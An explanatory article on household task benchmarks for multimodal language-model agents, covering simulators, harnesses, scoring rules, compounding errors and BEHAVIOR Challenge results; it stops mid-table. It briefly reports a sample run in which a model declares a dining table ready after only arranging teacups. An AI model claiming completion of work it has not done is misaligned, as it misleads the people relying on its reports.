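# Low average scores of multimodal language-model agents on household task benchmarks: what they show

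## How does a language model carry out household tasks in a simulator?

A household task benchmark tests how well a computer program can do chores, such as setting a table or tidying a bedroom, by controlling a body in a simulated home. Many of the programs tested today are multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take images as well as text as input. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. An MLLM by itself only produces text. To turn it into an embodied agent, a system that observes and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body, developers write software that sends it camera images and executes the commands it writes.

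Chores interest researchers because most are composite tasks. Clearing a table, for example, combines seeing, planning and moving objects. Models have tended to score low on these tasks. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on eight kinds of chore, and the best model averaged 24.53 out of 100. To interpret such a score, we need to know what a model does at each step of a task.

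### One attempt, from instruction to check

Suppose the instruction is "Put the cup in the sink." The example is invented, but its parts come from real benchmarks.

The agent attempts the task in a simulator, which is similar to a video game but keeps a more detailed record of every object in the room, including where it is, what contains it, and whether it is hot or cold. Zhang and colleagues built their simulated home in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. AI2-THOR, a collection of simulated rooms from the research institute Ai2, runs on a rival engine, Unity. The agent's body can be as simple as a capsule that moves around the room and interacts with objects, which is how Ai2 describes the one in AI2-THOR.

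Before the first step, the software around the model, which researchers call the harness, assembles a prompt. It contains the instruction, a list of the actions the model may use, and a first observation of the kitchen. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, an observation consists of a picture that joins three camera views (left-front, front and right-front) and a written list of objects, with an identifier, name, color, position and type for each. A model with such a list does not have to find the cup in the picture, because the list already gives its position.

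The model replies in text. For example, it might write a sentence reasoning that the cup is on the counter, then the call `PickUp(cup)`. The sentence has no effect on the kitchen. The harness passes the call to the simulator, which tries to execute it. Here the call fails because the agent is still standing by the door, and AI2-THOR by default lets an agent pick up only objects within 1.5 meters. According to Ai2's *environment state* page, a failed action leaves the scene unchanged, and the simulator returns a failure flag, an error message and a new camera frame.

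If the harness forwards that message, the next prompt includes the reason the action failed. The model then writes `MoveTo(cup)`, receives a close-up picture of the counter, and tries `PickUp(cup)` again, this time successfully. In AI2-THOR, the object by default "teleports" into the agent's hand, in the words of Ai2's *interactive physics* page, so no fingers close around the handle. The next picture shows the cup hanging in front of the camera. The model finishes the task with `MoveTo(sink)` and `Put(sink)`. For `Put(sink)`, the benchmark's designers can let the physics engine determine where the cup comes to rest, in which case it may roll and the result may differ between runs, or they can switch the physics off for that moment so that the cup stays put.

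Benchmarks differ in how much one call accomplishes. Zhang and colleagues also supply larger calls such as `MoveandPickUp(object)`, which would have prevented the model's first mistake. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with household, navigation and robot-arm tasks, lets the model write a plan of several actions at once. If one of them fails, the model plans again from that point.

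At step *t*, the simulator is in a state *s*ₜ, which the model never observes in full. The model receives an observation *o*ₜ, the goal *g*, and a history *h*ₜ of earlier observations and actions, and produces an action *a*ₜ. The simulator then computes the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ and renders a new observation *o*ₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. The model's parameters stay fixed during the episode, so its only record of earlier steps is the text and images that the harness keeps in the prompt. Choices about what to keep can change the score.

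In Zhang and colleagues' simulated home, an attempt ends when the model issues `finish_task()` or time runs out. Yang and colleagues allow 30 steps on household tasks. They also end an attempt after more than ten invalid actions, or when the model returns an empty plan because it wrongly treats the task as complete.

A short program then checks whether the task was done. AI2-THOR records which receptacles contain each object, so the program can look up the cup and see whether the sink is on its list. The result does not depend on what the model reports. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this an explicit rule in RobotWorld, a benchmark that covers a wide range of simulated robots. Under that rule, neither a completed call nor a written claim of completion establishes success. Their checker for one mug-placing task also requires that the mug touch the table and that the gripper have let go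 of it. Some benchmarks score the check as pass or fail, and others award partial credit.

A model can choose every action correctly and still fail a task because of a bug in the simulator. EmbodiedBench reports that the "put down" action in an earlier simulator sometimes left an object on top of the sink instead of inside it, so a model could give the right command for a cup and the cup would still not be in the sink. EmbodiedBench fixed this and other bugs before running its tests.

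### Models that choose actions and policies that move motors

Reports of "household task" scores cover two different kinds of system that are easily confused. The agent in the cup example is an MLLM that picks actions from a list. In the ALFRED-based part of EmbodiedBench, the list has eight kinds of action ("find", "pick up", "slice" and so on), which combine with the objects in the room to make between 171 and 298 specific options. The model can choose among them without being trained on robot data.

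The other kind is a robot policy, a model trained to output movements. The common type today is the vision–language–action model, or VLA. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two kinds by their output: a vision–language model processes images and text, whereas a VLA policy generates robot actions. Many VLAs contain a vision–language model, so architecture alone doesn't distinguish them. According to *MANGO* (2026), a VLA receives camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's own body at each control step. It produces a "chunk" of actions covering a short stretch of time, which the robot's control system turns into joint movements.

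An MLLM can pick up a cup by writing one correct line of text, `PickUp(cup)`, whereas a VLA has to make a series of small movements that end in a secure grip. Gao and colleagues use a similar example, in which the gripper closes without securing the cup, perhaps because the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement was late. None of these failures can occur in a simulator that puts the cup in the agent's hand on command. A low score from an MLLM in such a simulator therefore cannot be due to poor motor control, while a low score from a VLA may have little to do with planning. *LABSHIELD* (2026) similarly divides existing benchmarks into those that test an embodied "brain" and those that test a "motor system".

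Many systems combine the two. In SayCan, an early example that Gao and colleagues discuss, a language model rates how well each ready-made skill suits the request, and separately learned estimates rate how feasible each skill is at that moment. The robot can only use skills in its library, so it cannot wipe a surface if the library has no wiping skill. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a small vision–language model breaks a general instruction into short ones, and a separately trained VLA turns each of these into an eight-step movement. One reason for such a split is speed. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, recommends a dual system when a large model has to work alongside fast control.

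In an intermediate case, researchers ask a general-purpose MLLM to issue the robot commands itself. In EmbodiedBench, the model controls a simulated arm by writing seven whole numbers, for instance 57, 61, 20, 10, 60, 25 and 1. The first three give a position, the next three an orientation, and the last sets whether the gripper is open or closed. RobotWorld tests current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which send commands such as target angles for the joints. The simulated physics pauses while the model works out its next move, which would not happen in a real kitchen. Astra did best, completing 16 of 84 tasks, though the suite also includes driving, walking and flying. These scores measure MLLMs doing much of the work that the simulator did in the cup example.

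### From one attempt to one number

One attempt at one chore is weak evidence of an agent's ability, so benchmarks combine the results of many attempts. Authors use the terms for this inconsistently, and a toy example is the easiest way to define them.

An item is one specific problem, for example one with a particular cup, sink, kitchen and starting position. An episode is one attempt by one agent at one item, so three attempts at the same item are three episodes. A task family is a group of items of the same kind. A domain is a group of task families that the benchmark lists under one named ability. An aggregate score combines the results of several families into one number.

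Suppose a benchmark has three families with ten items each, and an agent makes one attempt at every item.

| Domain | Task family | Example of an item | Successful episodes | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Dishes to the sink | Put the cup in the sink | 9 of 10 | 90 |
| Tidying | Laundry to the basket | Put the sock in the basket | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| Counting | Objects in a room | Count the kitchen chairs | 0 of 10 | 0 |

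The plain average of the three family scores is 50, but the agent did not score 50 in any of the families. It did well with dishes and very poorly at counting.

Real benchmarks have the same structure. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), an early household benchmark, defines seven task types as templates with blanks to fill. Choosing an object (a potato), a destination (a counter top) and a room (kitchen number 8) turns "heat and place" into a concrete problem. Each such combination has three different random arrangements of the agent and the objects. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues has eight families in three domains, and its score of 24.53 is the average over the eight families.

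Reliability, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score stays the same when somebody repeats the measurement, either with the same agent on the same items or with a second grader. Yang and colleagues ran each RobotWorld task only once per model, so they did not estimate reliability.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, applies the idea to abilities such as "reasoning". A reliable benchmark can still lack construct validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score each time while its tasks cover too little of the ability.

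### How household benchmarks grew

Shridhar and colleagues released ALFRED as a preprint in December 2019 and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2020, when a benchmark usually used only one simulator. ALFRED uses 120 rooms in the AI2-THOR simulator and 25,743 instructions written by crowdworkers. At each step the agent chose among 13 actions, and to handle an object it also had to mark the object's pixels in the camera image. Neural networks trained on demonstrations completed fewer than 5% of the test tasks, while people with a keyboard and mouse completed 91% of a sample of 100. Other single-simulator benchmarks followed, including BEHAVIOR-1K in 2023 with a thousand household activities. As general language models replaced purpose-trained networks, researchers began to combine several environments in one benchmark. EmbodiedBench (2025) has 1,128 test items in four environments,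 two of them for household tasks, and RobotWorld (2026) draws its 84 tasks from 20 earlier projects. Newer work also reuses older simulators and tasks. MECoBench (2026), which tests teams of multimodal language-model agents, runs on VirtualHome, a simulator from 2018, and adapts five of its eight task templates from a 2021 benchmark. AgentSpec (2026) takes seven tasks from ALFRED and gives the agent a list of the visible objects within 1.5 meters, which the original agents did not have.

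## What did the eight-task home benchmark test, and how did 17 models score?

The score of 24.53 out of 100 comes from a paper that Zhang and colleagues at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University posted in September 2025 and revised that November. They believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from ordinary AI in that it can perform composite tasks, and that existing tests did not measure this ability. In their view, the Turing test depends too much on the human judge. They thought image-recognition datasets were limited because each covers one skill and developers end up tuning their models to them. Broader suites of questions cover many skills but give the model no environment to act in. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose eight everyday activities of early childhood, guided by human development from birth to age six, and built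 each of them in a simulated home.

### The eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues divide the tasks into three domains. In an appendix they list what the agent has to produce for each task and how they score it.

| Domain | Task | Output | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object understanding | Counting objects | Text answer | Accuracy of the answer |
| Object understanding | Selecting gifts | Text answer | Accuracy of the answer |
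| Spatial intelligence | Building blocks | Sequence of actions | Similarity of the result to the target shape |
| Spatial intelligence | Jigsaw puzzle | Sequence of actions | Credit for each piece in the correct position |
| Spatial intelligence | Understanding buttons | Text answer, after trying the buttons | Accuracy of the answer |
| Social activity | Setting tables | Sequence of actions | How sensible and neat the arrangement is |
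| Social activity | Tidying up rooms | Sequence of actions | Share of the relevant items stored correctly |
| Social activity | Preparing baggage | Sequence of actions | Points that differ by item, rescaled to 100 |

In the counting task, the agent has to walk around a room and count objects of one kind or color, the different colors in the room, or people doing a certain thing or wearing certain clothes. In the gift task, it picks a present from a set for an occasion such as Mother's Day or a visit to a sick friend.

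In the block task, the agent stands at a table with a stack of small cubes and builds a flat or three-dimensional shape from a description or pictures. In the jigsaw task, it rearranges square blocks, each showing part of a picture, to match a target image. In the button task, the room has buttons that control doors, fans or lights, and the agent must find out what each one does by trying it, then write down the answer.

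Setting tables covers dining tables, desks and tea tables, all cluttered at the start. Tidying covers bedrooms, kitchens, living rooms and studies, and two further variants come without instructions. In the baggage task, the agent looks for things to pack for a family trip, a visit to a friend's house, a summer camp or a spring picnic.

All eight scores run from 0 to 100, but a score of 20 means different things in different tasks. In tidying, it means the agent correctly put away a fifth of the items it should have. In counting, it means one right answer in five, with missing answers counted as wrong. In table setting, it is a judgment of how the table looks, made by "an automatic scoring system or human experts". Zhang and colleagues do not specify which of the two scored which tables, or how well they agreed. They also leave this unclear for the block task, but it matters less there because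 each block has a set place in the target, while a sensible tea table has no comparable standard.

The tidying score has a similar problem. Computing it requires someone to decide which items are out of place and where they belong. This is fairly easy when the agent is given an instruction, but in the variants without one, an agent could lose points for leaving a book on the bed even with good reason.

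### The agent

Every model operated the same virtual human with the same controls. The sample prompt describes the model as a young girl in the environment. Information about the room comes from the three joined camera views and the list of objects in JSON, a text format for structured data.

In the appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues mention object information for only six of the eight tasks. For counting and gifts, they list just the instruction and the images. Omitting object information makes sense for counting, since a model given a list of objects could count the chairs without looking at the room. But they also list no actions for counting, and an agent without actions can't walk around a room. Perhaps they left the actions out of the description. If not, the counting task only involved answering questions about images.

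The prompt gives the name, arguments, required conditions and effects of each action call, single or combined. Before each call, the model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, a format called ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). People can read this reasoning afterwards to see what the model was trying to do.

Zhang and colleagues print part of a sample run in which the agent has three minutes to prepare a dining table for three people. The model walks to the table, reports that three teacups there are in some disorder, and picks one up to rearrange them. At the end it writes that the teacups are neatly arranged and the table is therefore ready, then calls `finish_task()`. The printed part mentions no plates or cutlery. The scorer has to decide questions such as whether arranging three teacups counts as preparing the table. It is unclear whether the three minutes keep running while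 the model generates its replies, which would penalize models that reason at length.

Zhang and colleagues did not retrain the models or add the aids that developers often build around an agent, such as a separate memory, a searchable database or extra tools. They wanted to measure what the models can do by themselves, and they accept that this "may limit peak performance". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 24.53 without retraining or these aids, so a team trying to build the best possible household agent from the same model might have scored higher.

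### The scores

The next table shows six of the 17 models, from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI made o3, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and Meta made the two Llama models, which are available to download.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 48.00 | 54.00 | 36.00 | 32.00 | 36.00 | 6.00 |
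| Selecting gifts | 68.06 | 65.92 | 69.06 | 46.30 | 50.30 | 6.80 |
| Building blocks | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.75 | 10.00 | 3.75 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.05 | 6.40 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.58 | 4.60 |
| Understanding buttons | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Setting tables | 26.68 | 14.31 | 28.68 | 18.42 | 15.75 | 4.67 |
| Tidying up rooms | 22.77 | 18.77 | 16.00 | 6.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Preparing baggage | 12.38 | 10.30 | 9.50 | 8.18 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
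| Mean | 24.53 | 22.88 | 21.54 | 16.45 | 14.48 | 2.81 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, although it led in only one task, preparing baggage. The best score that any of the 17 models achieved on each task would still average only 26.6, so the models' averages aren't low because each is good at something different.

The high scores all came from the gifts and counting tasks, where the agent answers in text without handling any objects. GPT-5 scored 69.06 on gifts, and o3 scored 54 on counting. The highest score on the other six tasks was GPT-5's 28.68 for setting tables. Scores were lowest on the buttons task, where nine of the 17 models scored zero and the best, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, scored 5.

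The models' tidying scores vary more than their average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each put away about 23% of the items correctly, while seven models managed less than 2%. One of the seven was OpenAI's o4-mini, although its score of 66.40 for choosing gifts was close to GPT-5's.

All 17 jigsaw scores lie between 4.5 and 8, and their order has little to do with the rest of the results. Alibaba's Qwen-VL-plus, second from the bottom overall, scored 7.65, well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each piece in the correct position earns credit, so a few points might come from pieces placed there by luck. Zhang and colleagues do not report what random moves would score, so it is impossible to tell how much of these scores reflects any ability to do jigsaws.

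They also compare proprietary models with open ones and call the gaps between them "not substantial". This seems to understate them. The best proprietary model scored 24.53, ten points more than the best open one, Llama 4 Maverick. The two groups do overlap, though. Qwen-VL-plus, which is proprietary, averaged 8.33, less than two of the three Llama models.

### An earlier version and a reprint

These are the revised scores. In the September version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 25.36 and put o3 second with 24.88. For six of the eight tasks, the scores of all 17 models are identical in the two versions, to the second decimal. Only the jigsaw and button scores differ. Jigsaw scores originally ranged from 12.58 to 17.38, and 15 of the 17 then fell by more than half. On the button task, o3 fell from 8.33 to 3.33, while Doubao rose from zero to the top score.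 Presumably Zhang and colleagues reran or rescored these two tasks. The last-place model, originally listed as Llama 3.1, is listed as Llama 3.2 in the revision.

This changes the ranking but not the finding that the averages are low. In the revised table, o3 is third, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, although o3's other six scores are unchanged. The table is therefore not a reliable guide to which of two neighboring models is the better household agent.

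*TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the simulation platform behind the benchmark, repeats the revised table with the same scores for the same 17 models. Eight of the nine people who wrote the household paper also helped write the platform paper, and the scores match to the second decimal, so both tables probably come from one set of runs. The second table therefore shouldn't be counted as a replication or as evidence that another team would get the same results.

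In the platform paper, Sun and colleagues give no human score for the eight household tasks, though they include human players in two of their other tests. In one, the player has to find and clear away paper balls in a set of cluttered rooms. Humans always succeeded, and a program trained by trial and error succeeded 60% of the time. In the other, a robot has to cross a crowded intersection. A human at the keyboard scored 92.7 out of 100, and the better of two planning programs scored 43.1.

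They also gave many of the same models a seating problem. The agent talks to guests, explores the room, and works out who should sit where, given the guests' preferences and quarrels. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored highest, with 47.8, followed by o3 with 43.1 and GPT-5 with 42.7. The scoring and harness differ, so 47.8 and 24.53 are not directly comparable. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 24.53 as how these models generally perform in simulated homes.

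### The authors' conclusions and the limits they admit

Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "a substantial gap between current capabilities and general intelligence requirements". They call the weakness systemic because it appears in every family of models they tested. This is a fair reading of the table if the eight tasks are a representative sample of what general intelligence requires.

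They suggest that current models may score poorly because they rely on surface correlations between language, perception and motion, and lack a grounded understanding of objects, space and social life. They offer this only as a possibility, and their experiment doesn't test it. To test it, they would need tasks on which a model with real understanding would behave differently from one relying on surface correlations. A model that understood the room well but kept misusing the function calls could have earned the same low scores.

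Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran all their experiments in simulation and tested no humans. Because the tasks come from common activities of early childhood, they assumed that people could do them reliably, and compared the models only with one another. People can reliably set a real table, but it is less clear that they could do so by typing function calls while looking at three joined pictures, under a time limit. A human score under those conditions would show how much of the missing 75 points is due to the models and how much to the set-up.

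They also did not standardize difficulty across the tasks. They mention this as a possible source of bias, but it also weakens one of their main findings, that models are stronger in object understanding than in the other two domains. Sun and colleagues repeat the finding and call spatial reasoning, physical understanding and movement planning the weakest areas of current models. But choosing a present for a sick friend may be easier than copying a three-dimensional shape from three drawings. If so, a system with no particular weakness in spatial reasoning would show the same pattern.

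Zhang and colleagues mention that random variation between attempts may make the models look less robust. They do not report how many items each task contains or how often each model tried them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Newer models

The scores are for models available in 2025, some of which, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already more than a year old. Nobody appears to have rerun the eight tasks with models from 2026.

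The closest follow-up is *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the TongSIM simulator. Its co-authors include Zhenliang Zhang, the first author of the eight-task paper. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-Flash on 268 household tasks. On basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, the models succeeded 43% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the harness. On advanced tasks, which take about twice as many steps, they succeeded 3% to 12% of the time. One such task might be to tidy a room by shelving a book, closing a cabinet and switching off a lamp.

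These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 scores. The agent in EmbodiedCLBench picks each action from a list of candidates, which is easier than composing a command. But it may use at most three steps more than the shortest solution, and it gets no credit for tidying only part of a room. Huang and colleagues also found that the agent's success rate on advanced tasks rose substantially, to between 16% and 52%, when it first worked through two related basic tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe no such practice round in their test.

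The eight-task benchmark has no human comparison. *Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one, but for different tasks, which a system generates automatically in unfamiliar rooms. In this study, models with excellent results on public benchmarks did surprisingly poorly on basic perception. The models tested, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again date from 2025 or earlier.

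Stronger models have since done far better on other embodied benchmarks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 12 of them, mostly robot manipulation. The model could study demonstrations beforehand where these existed, and on most benchmarks it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on several tabletop and humanoid benchmarks, but its success rate on BEHAVIOR, which consists of long household activities, was among the lowest of the 12.

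## How does one attempt become a score?

Zhang and colleagues score their eight tasks with several rules, which measure qualities ranging from the accuracy of a written answer to the neatness of a table. The same attempt can score 0 under one rule and 75 under another.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the household benchmark BEHAVIOR-1K. A robot has to put three kitchen appliances in a cabinet and close it. The robot gets all three inside, but drops and damages one and leaves the cabinet open.

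### One episode under five rules

The benchmark's designers break the chore into four goal conditions, one for each appliance and one for the cabinet door. For each condition, let *g* be 1 if it is true when the episode ends and 0 if it is false.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, the score for *k* conditions is their product, *S* = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₖ. The open door makes one factor 0, so the episode scores 0. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores household planning tasks this way, but writes the rule as an equivalent logical "and".

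A partial-credit rule averages the conditions instead, *Q* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *k*. Three of the four conditions hold, so the episode scores 0.75, or 75 out of 100. Rasouli and colleagues propose a stricter version that gives no credit for an object the robot dropped or left on its side when it should stand upright. Under this version, the damaged appliance counts as a failure, and the score falls to 50.

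Illustrating the other three rules requires some invented additions to the example. Suppose the agent also has to report how many appliances are in the cabinet. It scores 100 for accuracy if it writes "three" and 0 if it writes "four". Suppose the designers also supply a target layout, in which each appliance has its own place on a shelf and the door is shut. If two appliances are in their places, the third is on the wrong shelf and the door is open, two of the four items match. Finally, suppose a person or an automatic scorer rates the result 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 because of the damaged appliance and the open door.

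| Scoring rule | Result in the example | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | One of four conditions fails | 0 |
| Share of conditions | Three of four conditions hold | 75 |
| Share, with no credit for dropped objects | Two of four conditions count | 50 |
| Accuracy of a text answer | The agent correctly reports three appliances | 100 |
| Similarity to a target | Two of four items match the layout | 50 |
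| Rating | 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5 | 40 or 25 |

There are two common ways to convert a rating of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5 into a score out of 100. Dividing 2 by 5 gives 40. Treating a rating of 1 as 0 and a rating of 5 as 100 gives 25.

Even for text answers, the score can depend heavily on how missing answers are counted. Huang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon four hard questions about directions in videos, five times each. Six of the 20 runs ended with a correct answer, four ended with a wrong one, and ten hit a token limit before the model answered. With missing answers counted as wrong, the score is 30%, although the model was right in six of the ten runs in which it answered.

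Similarity scores have a different weakness in that they can rise while the answers remain unusable. In another test, Huang and colleagues had an open-weight Qwen model draw boxes around the parts of objects that a robot should touch. They scored each box's overlap with the correct region from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). After the model reviewed its own answers, the average overlap rose from 0.034 to 0.152, but none of the nine boxes reached the 0.5 required to count as correct. A review with extra measuring tools produced a slightly lower average, 0.145, but one box passed.

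### How small errors add up

Most chores take many steps, and under an all-or-nothing rule the agent must complete every one. If a chore has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent completes the chore with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps and a 90% success rate at each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To complete half of its 20-step chores, the agent would need to succeed at nearly 97% of the steps.

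Partial credit raises the average score by an amount that depends on how the steps are connected. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time scores 90 on average if the chore is to put 20 socks in a basket, because dropping one sock doesn't affect the other 19. If each of the 20 steps requires the one before it, the first failure ends all progress. The expected share of completed steps is then (*p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ) / *n*, or about 40% for *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 20. Without partial credit, the agent would average 12 on either chore.

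The ability to retry matters even more. If the agent notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, its success rate rises from 90% to 99% per step and from 12% to 82% for the whole chore.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent, which is often false. An agent might make no mistakes in half of the kitchens and succeed at 80% of the steps in the other half, where the lighting is poor. Its average would still be 90% per step, but it would complete every chore in the well-lit kitchens and about 1% of those in the poorly lit ones, for an overall success rate of about 51%.

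Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether success on one goal is independent of success on earlier ones. Their agents each attempted ten sequences of five goals in CALVIN, a simulated robot-arm benchmark in which each goal starts from the state the previous one left behind. Five of the agents (Fable, Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Astra and Opus 5.5) reached the first goal in seven or eight sequences. If every later goal were as hard as the first and independent of the earlier ones, these agents should have reached the third goal in about three to five of their ten sequences (34% to 51%).

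Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5.5 each reached the third goal four times, as the formula predicts. Astra reached it seven times, so it lost at most one sequence after the first goal. Sol reached it once and Fable never did. Ten sequences are too few to say much about most of these differences, but Fable's result probably wasn't bad luck, since an agent with a 70% chance at each goal would miss the third goal in all ten sequences only about 1.5% of the time. The later goals may be harder than the first, although that would not explain Astra's result.

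The recorded runs show some ways that steps depend on one another. In one sequence, DeepSeek's model picked up a block, lost it while carrying it, and spent rounds 17 to 27 getting it back. It started stacking at round 28 and finished at round 37 of the 40 allowed. Opus 5.5 finished the same sequence in 18 rounds. If DeepSeek's model had dropped the block again, it might have run out of rounds and failed a later goal because of trouble with an earlier one.

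Bad code can have the same effect, because the agents control the arm by writing short programs. Of the 36 rounds in which Fable's code failed, 34 contained syntax errors. An agent that keeps writing invalid code loses rounds at every stage, which may be part of why Fable never reached a third goal. But correcting the code was rarely enough. In 62 of the 65 episodes with an execution error, the agent later got its code to run, but it finished only three of them.

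Across all ten agents, 18 episodes reached the fourth goal and only nine of these completed the fifth, so some attrition continued to the end. The formula *p*ⁿ is thus a good illustration of why long chores are hard, but a poor way to predict a particular agent's score. Predicting that score requires the success rate at each step among the attempts that reached that step.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenges

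The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest based on BEHAVIOR-1K, publishes both partial credit and full success for the same attempts. In 2025, 18 teams entered (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025). They had to use a simulated two-armed robot to do 50 household tasks, including cooking, cleaning and rearranging rooms. The leading entries were robot policies trained on human demonstrations, so their results measure motor control as well as planning. The organizers supplied 10,000 demonstrations, recorded by people who operated the robot remotely and took an average of 6.6 minutes per task.

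In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams tried each task once from each of ten starting arrangements, with a time limit of twice the average human time. The organizers then tested the top five on ten further arrangements per task that the teams had not seen. The challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines the ranking metric, the Q-score, as the fraction of goal conditions satisfied at the end of the episode. If a goal can be satisfied in several ways, the scorer uses the one that the result matches best. The organizers average the Q-scores over all tasks.

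Taken literally, this formula would give a robot credit for a refrigerator door that was closed from the start. But four teams had a Q-score of exactly zero, so such credit seems to be rare, or the software may not count it.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists these results for the top five:

| Team | Success rate, unseen arrangements | Q-score, unseen arrangements | Success rate, public arrangements | Q-score, public arrangements |
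|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 12.4% | 0.260 | 11.2% | 0.261 |
| Comet (NVIDIA Research) | 11.4% | 0.251 | 14.4% | 0.183 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 10.8% | 0.159 | 14.0% | 0.194 |
| The North Star (Huawei) | 7.6% | 0.120 | 12.8% | 0.170 |
| Embodied Intelligence | 5.2% | 0.095 | 6.2% | 0.111 |

Both metrics put the teams in the same order on the unseen arrangements, which decided the contest, but not on the public ones. Robot Learning Collective, the winner, had the highest public Q-score but only the fourth-highest success rate. Part of the disagreement comes from missing data. *Openpi Comet* (2025), the NVIDIA team's report, explains that the team's public Q-score came from an evaluation it could not finish by the deadline, and gives 0.22 as the actual figure. That correction does not change the winner's rank on either metric.

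The size of the gap between teams also depends on the metric. With 50 tasks and ten arrangements, each team had 500 final attempts. The top three teams completed 62, 57 and 54 of them. Their Q-scores differ much more, mostly because of partial credit for failed attempts. A full success has a Q-score of 1, so subtracting a team's number of successes from its total Q-score gives the credit from its failures. The failed attempts of the top two teams satisfied about 16% of the goal conditions on average, compared with about 5% for the other three.

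Three independent researchers developed the winning policy, which they describe in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025). The policy failed some tasks in all ten trials. The Robot Learning Collective write on their project page that these tasks do not seem impossible in general, but usually contain one tricky step. That step may require such precision that even the human operators often fail at it, or a sequence that the robot has to follow a little more carefully than it can.

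One step that usually fails is enough to make a task's success rate very low. Suppose nine steps succeed 95% of the time and a tenth succeeds 5% of the time. The chance of completing all ten is about 3%. Applying the formula *p*ⁿ to the average success rate per step, 86%, would give 22%.

The winners do not consider task length a fundamental obstacle. Longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong, which makes full success harder, but the robot can still earn partial credit. After a missed grasp, their robot often kept its empty gripper closed and carried on, because the demonstrations showed only successful attempts. They added a simple rule that reopened the gripper in such cases, which made the robot try again.

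### The 2026 results

In 2026 the organizers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, but scores still rose sharply. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the report of the second-placed team, IF1001, lists the official results on unseen arrangements. The North Star, fourth the year before, won with a success rate of 48.2% and a Q-score of 0.683. IF1001 had 41.2% and 0.615, and Cyber had 39.6% and 0.596. Both metrics again put the leading teams, this time the top six, in the same order.

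Scores also rose on the 50 tasks from 2025, so the new tasks are not the reason for the increase. On those 50 tasks, IF1001 had a success rate of 38.1% on public arrangements, more than three times the previous winner's 11.2%. The 2025 winners also improved, though less, and finished ninth. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that the Q-score of their trained policy on the same tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371.

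Their entry also used a general-purpose language model, GPT-6 Astra, for 14 tasks on which the trained policy was weak. After a practice session, Astra controlled the robot through software tools. Its average Q-score on these tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. This gap overstates Astra's general advantage, because the team chose the 14 tasks after seeing Astra do better on them. He and colleagues report a more informative test on the full set, in which another team ran Astra once on each of the 100 tasks with notes prepared from the demonstrations. Astra completed 37% of the tasks. Preparation and execution took more than 400 minutes per task on average.

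Selecting the best of several attempts can raise a score even more than selecting tasks. The simulator is not fully deterministic, so the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next from the same starting arrangement. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 winner's published policy, the results for three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. He and colleagues calculated what their own system would have scored if they had picked its best results from all their past evaluations:

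| Choice of results | Success rate | Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed system, average of three rounds | 40.9% | 0.613 |
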